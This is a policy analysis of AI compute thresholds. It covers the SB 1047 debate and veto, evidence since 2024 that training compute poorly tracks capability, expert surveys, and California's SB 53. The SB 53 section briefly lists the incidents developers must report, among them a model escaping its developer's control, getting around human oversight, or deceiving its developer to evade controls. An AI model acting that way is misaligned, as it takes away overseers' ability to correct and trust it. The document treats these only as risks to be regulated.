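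Its complaint that the fine-tuning threshold had no cost test was correct, and the August amendments added one. The test would have made little difference at first, because 3 × 10^25 operations already cost about $21 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. The $10 million test would have excluded fine-tuning at that scale only after prices had roughly halved.

Andreessen Horowitz's argument about growth was also partly right. The firm cited an estimate that training compute was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the largest published model of mid-2024 would have had a successor above 10^26 operations within a year. The firm compared the bill to export controls from the 1990s whose definition of a supercomputer would now include a smartphone. That is a serious problem for a threshold based on compute alone, but SB 1047 also had a cost threshold of $100 million. Cheaper chips would have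 let developers buy more operations before reaching it, so start-ups would have come under the law only if they spent more.

### Objections to liability, shutdowns and state rules

Several of the best-known objections to the bill were unrelated to its compute threshold. The companies that signed Y Combinator's letter claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". At the time, the bill required officers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake about a model's risks would not be a crime. Andreessen Horowitz answered that officers would still fear prosecution because the risks were so uncertain, and that lawyers would pad the reports with every possible danger. Anthropic also wanted the reference to perjury removed, and the August version of the bill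 replaced the sworn certification with an ordinary signed statement.

The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should fall on the person who intends harm rather than on a developer who could not foresee it. It also objected that developers could not release open models if they had to be able to shut down every copy, because the copies are on other people's computers. The Assembly committee therefore limited the shutdown requirement to models and derivatives under the developer's control.

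This did not satisfy Lofgren (2024), the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. She wrote that no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off. More importantly, she expected developers to stop releasing open models if the law held them responsible for what others did with them. She cited academic research to argue that there was little evidence of mass casualties from advanced models, and pointed to a federal report that had advised against restricting open models at that time.

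Her objection to liability partly concerned the fine-tuning threshold. The higher that threshold, the more a stranger could change an open model while its original developer remained responsible. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, on the bill's campaign website, replied that a developer could release any covered model openly after suitable tests. But if the Assembly committee was right about how little fine-tuning it takes to change a model, those tests could not cover every later version. A lower threshold would not have solved this, since removing safeguards takes very little compute. Replacing the requirement for "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care" probably helped open developers more than any change to the threshold would have.

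Lofgren also thought the science of safety testing was too immature to support the bill, and that the bill would make developers follow guidance that did not yet exist. The campaign replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the guidance was not compulsory and that the federal standards agency had published some guidance in July. After the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the improvements but still saw "substantial problems" with the bill's construction.

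OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill on 21 August without discussing the threshold. It argued that national security was a matter for the federal government and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Wiener answered that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He had also argued that Congress was unlikely to act.

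Some opponents relied on one another. Lovely, who supported the bill, reports in *Lies and deception* that former House speaker Nancy Pelosi cited both the House members and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford AI researcher who also opposed the bill. OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the House members. Lovely called several of their claims false. The number of prominent opponents is therefore a weaker guide to the bill's faults than their specific objections.

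### Anthropic's amendments

Anthropic was the most influential critic willing to accept the bill. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) said it would support the bill only if the legislature made a long list of changes. The company wanted every developer that spent more than $100 million on a model to publish a safety protocol, and the state to punish false statements about it. The state would not have dictated the protocol's contents, but if a catastrophe followed, the protocol's quality would have helped decide whether the developer was liable.

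Anthropic's position on liability was nearly the opposite of the Chamber's. Anthropic accepted that a laptop maker should not be liable for a terrorist's use of a laptop, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent it. But a developer can train an AI model to refuse, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to look for catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

Anthropic asked for two changes to the bill's thresholds. It wanted the Government Operations Agency to be able to raise the compute and cost figures as people learned more about risk, but did not ask that the agency be able to lower them. It also proposed a fine-tuning threshold of $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. The legislature adopted the $10 million but not the percentage. For a model that had cost $1 billion, Anthropic's version would have set the threshold at $100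 million, leaving the original developer responsible for much more heavily altered copies.

The August amendments also removed the proposed Frontier Model Division and limited the penalties for violations that had not caused harm. The deadline for reporting incidents stayed at 72 hours, although Anthropic had asked for 15 days so that staff could deal with the incident first. Anthropic told Newsom in a second letter, dated 21 August, that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain. It still worried about the audits, the Attorney General's power to seek court orders before harm occurred, and the rules for cloud providers. It thought the thresholds clearly targeted companies like itself and largely spared smaller ones.

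When Anthropic endorsed Wiener's next bill a year later, it wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" SB 1047. This criticism was harsher than its letter to Newsom but consistent with its first letter, which objected to the state setting standards for a young field.

### What the veto message argued

Newsom (2024) centered his veto on the threshold. He asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model or on "the system's actual risks". He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe and that developers should have safety protocols, but he wanted a law based on evidence about how AI was developing.

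Newsom's main complaint was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and so could give the public "a false sense of security". He said smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so, but he gave no example and did not claim that the largest models were safe. On its own, this argument shows only that the bill was incomplete. He could have signed it and asked the legislature for a second bill on smaller models.

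Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 overlooked small, specialised models is a weak argument for a lower general threshold. He was also worried about curtailing innovation, and a lower threshold would have brought in more companies. A general threshold low enough to cover a specialised biology model trained with 10^23 operations would also have covered a great many ordinary chatbots. President Biden's executive order had avoided this problem by setting a separate threshold for biological models. SB 1047 had no such threshold, and its cost test would have prevented the agency from covering cheap models of any kind. Newsom did not ask for a separate biology threshold, although one would have answered part of his complaint.

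The bill's original performance test would have dealt better with small models that have broad abilities. It would have covered a model that performed like one trained with 10^26 operations, however little compute its developer had used. The legislature had removed the test by September in response to complaints about clarity, which widened the gap in coverage that the governor criticised.

Newsom's second complaint does call for a different measure. He faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk environments, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. France, Germany and Italy had taken a similar position on the AI Act in 2023. Regulating by use is poorly suited to the harms SB 1047 addressed, because a person planning a biological attack might only need a chatbot to answer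 questions, which is one of its most basic functions.

The blogger thezvi argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the state should require safe development because it could not enforce limits on use against users, let alone against the systems themselves. That is persuasive for openly released models, but less so for models accessed through a company's servers, where the company can monitor use and close accounts.

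SB 1047 did require developers to assess the actual risks of any model that met its compute and cost threshold. Newsom had more reason to object to the yearly duties that followed, which would have been the same for a model that passed its assessment as for one with worrying results. An exemption based on test results would have fixed this while keeping the threshold.

Newsom also wrote that any framework had to keep pace with the technology, but he did not mention the yearly updates planned from 2027. These would have helped exempt harmless large models, but could not have added the smaller models he was worried about, because the bill's cost test was fixed.

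Wiener said the veto left companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The experts' report helped shape the law that Wiener carried the following year.

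## Evidence since 2024 on whether training compute identifies the riskiest models

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because he doubted that a model's training compute indicates how risky it is. Researchers have since counted the models above each threshold, forecast how many more will cross it, and compared training compute with test scores. None of this work measures harm, so it tests only the first step in the argument for thresholds, which is that more compute makes a model more capable.

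### Models above 10^25 and 10^26

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI development, publishes the most complete list of models trained with at least 10^25 operations. By mid-2025 it had identified 33 and estimated that two of them exceeded 10^26. It thought another 22 were probably below 10^25 but could not rule out that they had reached it.

Most of these figures are rough. Epoch AI rated nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, usually because the developer had published the model's size and the amount of training data. For many others, it inferred compute from test scores or reasoned that a company with a lot of hardware had probably used it. Inflection reported that its Inflection-2.5 model had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, or about 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU threshold. Epoch AI put the model at 10^25 FLOP because Inflection-2.5 outperformed an earlier Inflection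 model trained with that much compute.

The two models above 10^26 were xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The estimate for Grok 3, 4.6 × 10^26, is fairly solid, but Epoch AI could only guess at a range for Claude Opus 4, from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Only Grok 3 had clearly crossed the American threshold by mid-2025.

The table below shows the counts alongside the forecasts in Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which give a median and a 90% interval.

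| Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2023 | 4 | 0 |
| End of 2024 | 24 | 0 |
| Mid-2025 | 33 | 2 |
| End of 2026 (forecast) | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Epoch AI's list stops in mid-2025, and leading developers have been publishing fewer details of their training. In September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. The compute behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so someone has probably done a larger run by now. A LessWrong post, *model size scaling in 2023 2031*, gives a guess of about 1.3 × 10^27 operations for a leading model of 2026. If the BIS rule had taken effect, its quarterly reports would have given the US government actual figures.

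### Forecasts and what lawmakers expected

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects that about 30 notable models will have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. A model counts as notable if, for example, it set a record on a recognised test, cost a lot to train or has many users.

Epoch AI's projection starts with the largest training run of each year. Its size depends on how much a developer spends on a cluster, how much computing a dollar buys and how long the run lasts. Epoch AI assumes that other models will be spread below the largest one much as they were between 2010 and 2024, with an adjustment for how many fall near the top. It also assumes that the number of new notable models each year will keep growing by 18% annually. It then draws that many models from the distribution and counts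 how many exceed a given threshold.

In the middle scenario, the most expensive cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. If spending levels off and that cluster costs only $30 billion, 61 models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030. If it costs about $1 trillion and many more companies compete near the top, 528 models exceed the threshold. Even for the start of 2027, the scenarios range from about 10 models to about 80.

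Kumar and Manning start from the total computing power available for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year. They divide it between training and other uses, and then divide the training share among models of different sizes. Their median forecast for the end of 2026 is 24 models above 10^26 FLOP, close to Epoch AI's 30. For the end of 2027, they expect 47 and Epoch AI expects 80.

The agreement between the two forecasts for 2026 is weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models. Kumar and Manning also checked their method against the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, all of which fell within their 90% intervals. But they had fitted the model to data from 2017 to 2023, so the check did not test it on years outside that data.

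A law would not cover exactly these models either. Kumar and Manning point out that some will never be on sale in the EU or the US. A company that modifies someone else's model may also have duties of its own.

In August 2026 the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* used Epoch AI's projection to criticise the 10^26 threshold. It argued that the threshold was meant to cover a handful of systems but was on course to cover a couple of hundred.

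Lawmakers had varied aims for their thresholds. BIS expected its threshold to cover at most 15 companies, and it planned to question companies rather than examine every model. Twelve companies made the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, so 30 models above 10^26 operations could easily come from fewer than 15 companies. The EU's threshold of 10^25 fits its purpose less well. In October 2023 the Spanish presidency wanted a threshold at the level of the best models of 2024 and 2025. Training the largest model of 2024 took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and Grok 3 took more than ten times that, so 10^25 was too low by the presidency's standard.

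The number of models also matters more in the EU, where duties apply to each one. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. If Kumar and Manning's median of 77 models is right and all of them are on sale in the EU, there would be about two per staff member.

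A rise in the number of models above a threshold does not prove that the threshold is wrong. If a model is dangerous because of what it can do, and 200 models can do it, the law should probably cover all 200. But if the main danger comes from abilities that no earlier model had, most of the 200 need no special attention. Kumar and Manning raise the question of which is the case but do not settle it.

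### How capability comes apart from training compute

In a 2024 critique, Sara Hooker made an early version of the other objection, that compute is the wrong thing to measure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She also pointed out that techniques applied when a model answers, such as having it reason step by step or keep the best of many attempts, can change what it does without further training.

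When she wrote, training compute still predicted test scores fairly well. In work on its list, Epoch AI fitted curves to models whose compute it knew, hid one model at a time, and estimated the hidden model's compute from its scores. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, for models whose compute covered a fiftyfold range. That is a strong relationship, but Epoch AI used only a few models and left out those less efficient than Meta's Llama 3 family, so the real relationship was weaker.

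A twofold difference in training compute matters near a threshold. Meta's Llama 3 70B took 6.3 × 10^24 operations and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24, both below the EU threshold of 10^25. Their scores were typical of models trained above the threshold, with about 2 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^25 operations respectively.

Epoch AI did not try the method on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because it suspected the relationship might be different for them. Developers began releasing such models in September 2024, a few months after Hooker's paper, and these models have since done much to weaken the link.

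Better algorithms gradually weaken the link between training compute and risk by reducing the compute needed for a given level of performance. According to Epoch AI, existing estimates of the saving range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. At those rates, a model that needed 10^26 operations when President Biden signed his order in October 2023 would need between 7 × 10^23 and 1.7 × 10^25 three years later. That could put it far below the EU threshold or a little above it.

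Developers find these savings by running experiments, which do not count towards the finished model's total. Experiments took most of OpenAI's compute in 2024, according to media reports cited in Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. A developer with worse training methods can train a very large model and gain little from its size. Grok 4 may be an example. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, but that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that it lacked the other companies' algorithmic improvements.

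Distillation can weaken the link between training compute and capability much faster. A developer has a strong model answer a large set of questions, often with its reasoning written out, and trains a smaller model to reproduce the answers. The smaller model gains abilities that took a great deal of compute to create, but that compute counts toward the larger model's total. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes this as decoupling what a model can do in use from the original training run.

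*Scale or Reason?* (2025) tested whether the gains hold up when the compute for both training and use is counted. It compared small models trained on ordinary answers with others trained on reasoned answers to the same questions. At both 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, the models trained on reasoned answers offered the best trade-offs between accuracy and compute. Models of this size are very small by legal standards. Training one with 14 billion parameters, even on ten trillion tokens, would take only about 8.4 × 10^23 operations.

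The experiment does not show that a distilled model can match the leading ones. The evidence is better on how quickly other developers catch up, whatever their method. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best openly released model for cyber tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Distillation, the developer's own large training runs, or both could explain such a short lag, so it does not show whether such models stay below a compute threshold.

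Counting the larger model's training compute toward the smaller model's total would nominally close the gap, but it would also put every model that had learned from a leading one over the threshold, however small it was and however little it had learned.

Reinforcement learning after pre-training has produced the clearest case of a better model trained with less total compute. The developer gives a pre-trained model problems with checkable answers, such as programming tasks, lets it make many attempts, and adjusts its parameters to favour successful attempts. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most developers used to use about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for all later training. It says that from late 2024, new techniques improved later training so much that developers could cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same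 performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training now needs $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but it did better on many tasks, including coding and search, and was state of the art on Epoch AI's capabilities index. A regulator ranking the two by training compute would have put the less capable model first.

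Outsiders could not say whether one of the best models of August 2025 would have been above the American threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's list puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25, but the $200 million in Epoch's later illustration would buy almost 3 × 10^26 operations at the prices Heim and Koessler used.

Epoch AI expected the drop in compute to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers could scale up training after pre-training tenfold every four months, so it would soon make up a large part of the total. A count that covers every stage, like the EU's, would include that growth. Heim and Koessler proposed counting only pre-training, which was reasonable when later stages added about 1% but would now leave out the stage that developers have been expanding fastest.

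Inference compute is harder to deal with because a count of training operations cannot include it. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that the AI Act and the 2023 executive order set no threshold for it. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability might take 10^26 training operations in a model that answers immediately, but only 10^24 in one that makes up the difference with inference compute.

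The measured effect of extra inference can also be small. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index, and GPT-5 Pro, which uses more compute for each answer, scored 150.3, a difference well within the margin of error. Both models already reason at length, so the comparison does not measure how much reasoning improves scores over no reasoning. The computing available for long tasks is growing quickly in any case. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity as a whole had grown 2.6-fold.

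### What experts thought in late 2024

Experts were divided about compute thresholds before most of this evidence existed. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, August 2025) gathered the views of 166 people from academia, government, companies and civil society in September and October 2024. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

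| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Compute thresholds should pick out systems for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| A developer that crosses one should notify the government | 0.65 |
| A developer that crosses one should notify an independent public body | 0.79 |
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

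Opinion varied more on the first statement than on any of the other 97, partly because private-sector respondents differed from the rest. On using compute to pick out systems for scrutiny, as Heim and Koessler propose, private-sector respondents averaged −0.17 and the others 0.79. Only about 25 respondents said they worked in the private sector, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The private-sector average contrasts with the comments that the main trade associations sent BIS that same October, which did not ask for a different measure.

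The respondents preferred capability thresholds (1.13), but agreed even more strongly that the limits of existing tests make such thresholds hard to set and apply (1.21). A public consultation with 45 participants had similar results. Twenty-five called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, 26 wanted it used alongside other thresholds, three thought it was enough, and four strongly opposed it. One participant described compute as a "crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy for risks".

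Schuett and colleagues caution that the survey had no direct question about whether thresholds were a good idea, and so may have suggested that they were. Jonas Schuett had co-signed GovAI's 2023 request for reports on large training runs. A more serious limit is that respondents answered just as the first reasoning models appeared, and some may have changed their minds since, in either direction.

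### Other possible triggers

The alternatives differ in what they measure and in how early a regulator could use them.

| Trigger | What it measures | Earliest use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Operations used in training | Before training, from the developer's plans | Efficient or distilled models below the number |
| Capability test | What a model can do in the test | Once there is a model to test | No notice of planned training |
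| Relative compute threshold | Operations compared with the largest run so far | Before training, if the largest run is known | Older models that remain dangerous |
| Company test | Revenue or research spending, for example | Before any particular training run | Small companies with capable models |

A capability test comes closest to what these laws are concerned with. The Center for Data Innovation asked BIS for performance thresholds in 2024 but did not propose a test. In its 2026 article, it called for Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation work with companies on a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. It argued that fixed numerical thresholds burden harmless large models and leave dangerous smaller ones unregulated.

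The evidence on distillation and reinforcement learning supports the second half of that argument. But the proposal has the same timing problem as the 2024 one, because a duty to give notice before training needs another trigger. The article praises the AI Act for defining its stricter class by comparison with the most advanced models, but the Act combines that definition with a compute threshold, which lets providers know when they must notify regulators.

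A relative threshold would keep the number of new models covered each year steady, while under a fixed threshold that number keeps growing. Kumar and Manning suggest that a regulator could check every three months which model used the most training compute, then cover any new model trained with at least a tenth as much. They forecast that 14 to 16 new models a year would qualify between 2025 and 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35.

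The regulator would first have to know the size of the largest run. The threshold in 2026 would be about 5 × 10^25 if that run was Grok 4's, or 1.3 × 10^26 if the LessWrong estimate is right. Both are fairly close to the existing American threshold, so a relative threshold would make more difference in later years than now. It would also have all the weaknesses of compute as a measure. A model that can help someone make a weapon could fall below the threshold because a competitor had trained a larger one, even though the first model was no safer than before.

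Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed in 2025 that rules should apply to companies rather than models, such as companies that spend more than a set amount a year on AI research and development. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, the year it released a flagship model that took less compute to train than the previous one. A spending test would have covered OpenAI throughout, and accounts are harder to misread than a count of operations spread over several stages of training. But a small company that distilled a leading model could stay below the spending threshold. California has since combined the two approaches by adding a revenue test to a compute threshold.

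Regulators could also pay more attention to how people use models. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict use and found that fifteen rely on technology already in commercial use. They work mainly when the company running the model cooperates, and none was adequate against a hostile government running a model itself. Such controls could cover inference compute, which training thresholds don't count, but governments could not use them to learn about a model still in training.

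### How well the first-filter argument holds up

Defenders of compute thresholds accept many of these criticisms. Heim and Koessler argue that a first filter can be imperfect as long as it takes few resources to apply, leads only to closer examination, and is easy to update. Kumar and Manning endorse the idea of a first filter in the same paper where they forecast that the number of models above the thresholds will rise.

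The argument about cost holds up well. Developers have to plan and pay for their computing, and the companies involved are few and mostly rich. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* warns that some companies may not track the exact total, but regulators can accept estimates, as the European Commission does.

A compute threshold also has to be low enough to catch the leading models. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, or up to about 6 × 10^25 operations. A threshold of 10^25 would have caught most of these models, while 10^26 would have missed them, although any developer with a large enough computing cluster would still have had to report to BIS.

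The evidence is weaker for using the threshold to exempt models as safe, as Senator Wiener did when he defended SB 1047. Epoch AI expects any capability of the leading models to be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year. Training compute can therefore help a government find the developers likely to reach a dangerous capability first, but it poorly predicts who will have that capability a year later.

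Governments have done little to update the thresholds they chose in 2023. Part of the difficulty is that a regulator first has to decide what to hold constant. To keep covering about the same number of models each year, it would have to raise the threshold roughly fivefold a year, in line with the growth in compute used for the largest training runs. To keep covering the same capabilities, it would have to divide the threshold by between 1.8 and 5.3 each year. If the threshold stays the same, more models cross it every year, and the models below it become more capable.

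## California's SB 53 and the addition of a revenue test in 2025

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047, which he had vetoed a year earlier, partly because it defined dangerous models by their cost and compute. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose how they handle catastrophic risks, and most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

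### The Working Group's advice on thresholds

The experts Newsom enlisted after the veto became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They published a draft in March 2025 and a final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June. The report took no position on any bill.

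The report sorts thresholds by what they measure.

| Basis of the threshold | Example | The Working Group's view |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees, revenue | Generally undesirable in their usual forms |
| The cost of making the model | Training compute | At most a first filter, never used alone |
| The model | Results of tests for dangerous capabilities | Promising, but it is unclear which tests to trust |
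| The model's impact | Number of commercial users | Promising, but developers may not have the figures |

Bommasani and colleagues advised lawmakers to start from the purpose of a rule. A rule meant to protect start-ups could exempt companies with few staff or little revenue, while one meant to prevent misuse could rely on capability tests. They advised lawmakers to then ask how early a developer can know the figure used for the threshold, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. They warned that a rule may achieve little if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them, and cited an earlier AI policy in New York as an example.

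The group objected to thresholds based on the developer because small companies can build powerful models, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had done. Such thresholds could also cover huge companies from other industries that were only experimenting with AI. The group repeated many of the criticisms of compute thresholds that researchers had made since 2023, but accepted that compute might work as a first filter that is easy to apply.

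More than 60 people and organisations commented on the draft. Academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of the comments. Many commenters wanted thresholds that could change over time. Some thought compute thresholds useful and necessary, and others wanted the group to dismiss them more firmly, but everyone who discussed them acknowledged significant flaws. The group's summary does not name the commenters, so it does not show whether the split was between safety groups and companies.

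Other commenters asked California to regulate particular uses of AI, or to avoid rules that clashed with those of other states and the EU. Some argued that AI companies were more open about safety than the tobacco and oil companies the draft had compared them to. In the final version, the group strengthened its criticism of relying on compute alone, citing distillation and better algorithms as further reasons. It also advised lawmakers to allow for replacing the metric itself as well as the threshold number.

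### The two-step test

The final text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a developer that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it.

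SB 53's compute count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. The 2024 federal draft left open whether to count this later compute. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data or the compute used to train a stronger model that a developer distils into its own.

SB 53 also omits SB 1047's separate threshold for companies that modify someone else's model, which had caused much of the confusion over the earlier bill. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that "the person has used", so a company that lightly fine-tunes another developer's frontier model does not seem to become one itself.

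### What developers report

Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

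| Report | Who owes it | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Reviewed yearly; major changes published within 30 days |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | The public | By the release of a new or substantially modified model |
| Critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery |
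| Incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Police or another suitable authority | Within 24 hours of discovery |
| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |

A company's framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, what it does if it finds them, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased model weights. The framework must also cover the risks of models the company uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The state sets no standards for these practices, but the company must follow its own framework.

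The basic transparency report lists the model's release date, languages, intended uses and a few similar facts. Large developers also summarize their risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. Companies can put this information in the system cards that many already publish with new models. They can redact trade secrets and security details if they explain the redactions in general terms and keep the full version for five years.

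The Act recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

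These reports do not have to state how much compute a model took. Developers also do not have to tell California that they have started a training run or passed 10^26 operations, though the 2024 draft would have required them to tell the US Commerce Department. Each company applies the compute test to itself, the arrangement the Working Group had warned about.

### Three invented developers

Suppose a company called Aster had $3 billion in revenue last year. It pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then used 3 × 10^25 more for reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but the total is 1.2 × 10^26, so Aster is a large frontier developer and must file every report in the table. If it fails to follow its own framework or file a report, the Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

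Birch is a start-up that earned $60 million last year and used its investors' money to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. It must publish the basic transparency report and report critical incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework or have to send the state summaries of internal risk. It also faces little pressure to comply, because the Act's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. If Birch earns more than $500 million this year, the fuller duties will apply from next January. They would also apply if a company with that much revenue took control of Birch.

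Cedar earned $40 billion last year. It used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a model on the outputs of a much stronger one. Cedar has no obligations under the Act, however capable its model is, because it did not meet the compute test, and the revenue test applies only to companies that have.

The revenue test is meant to spare companies like Birch, and it should become more useful as computing gets cheaper and more start-ups train models with over 10^26 operations. SB 1047's cost test would have exempted a cheaply trained model entirely, while SB 53 still imposes a few duties on its developer. But a company's revenue is a poor guide to what it can afford to train. At the prices Heim and Koessler used in 2024, $500 million would buy about 7 × 10^26 operations, more than the largest training run known to Epoch AI by September 2026. A well-funded company with few customers could use that much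 compute to train a model without having to publish a safety framework.

### What remained of SB 1047

SB 53 kept SB 1047's compute threshold, its plan for a public computing cluster and some protection for whistleblowers. It dropped the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, the yearly audits and the checks on cloud customers. Under SB 1047, the maximum penalty for a first violation that caused harm would have been more than $10 million. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue.

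The legislature narrowed SB 53 further in the bill's last weeks. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the amendments were meant to address opponents' concerns.

| Provision | Before the late amendments | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue test for the fuller duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
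| Updating the definitions | Attorney General could issue regulations | Department of Technology advises the legislature |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Risk assessments for internal models | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries |

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. In a later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), he noted that the new protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They do not cover an engineer who notices a problem by chance or an outside tester.

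The gap is smaller than it first appears, because an older California law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law, and SB 53 makes it a breach for a large developer to ignore its own framework. The engineer would still be unprotected when reporting a danger that involved no breach. The Working Group had raised this problem and suggested that lawmakers protect a wider range of reports.

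### Who changed their minds

Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 was that it overlooked smaller, specialised models. SB 53 also excludes them, since it covers only general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The legislature acknowledged in the Act that models from smaller companies might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that another law might then be needed. Newsom's decision to sign SB 53 suggests that he cared more about the duties attached to the threshold than about the threshold itself.

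Anthropic moved from cautious approval of SB 1047 to full support for SB 53. The new bill closely resembles what the company proposed in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, but it leaves out the proposed link between a company's safety protocol and its liability.

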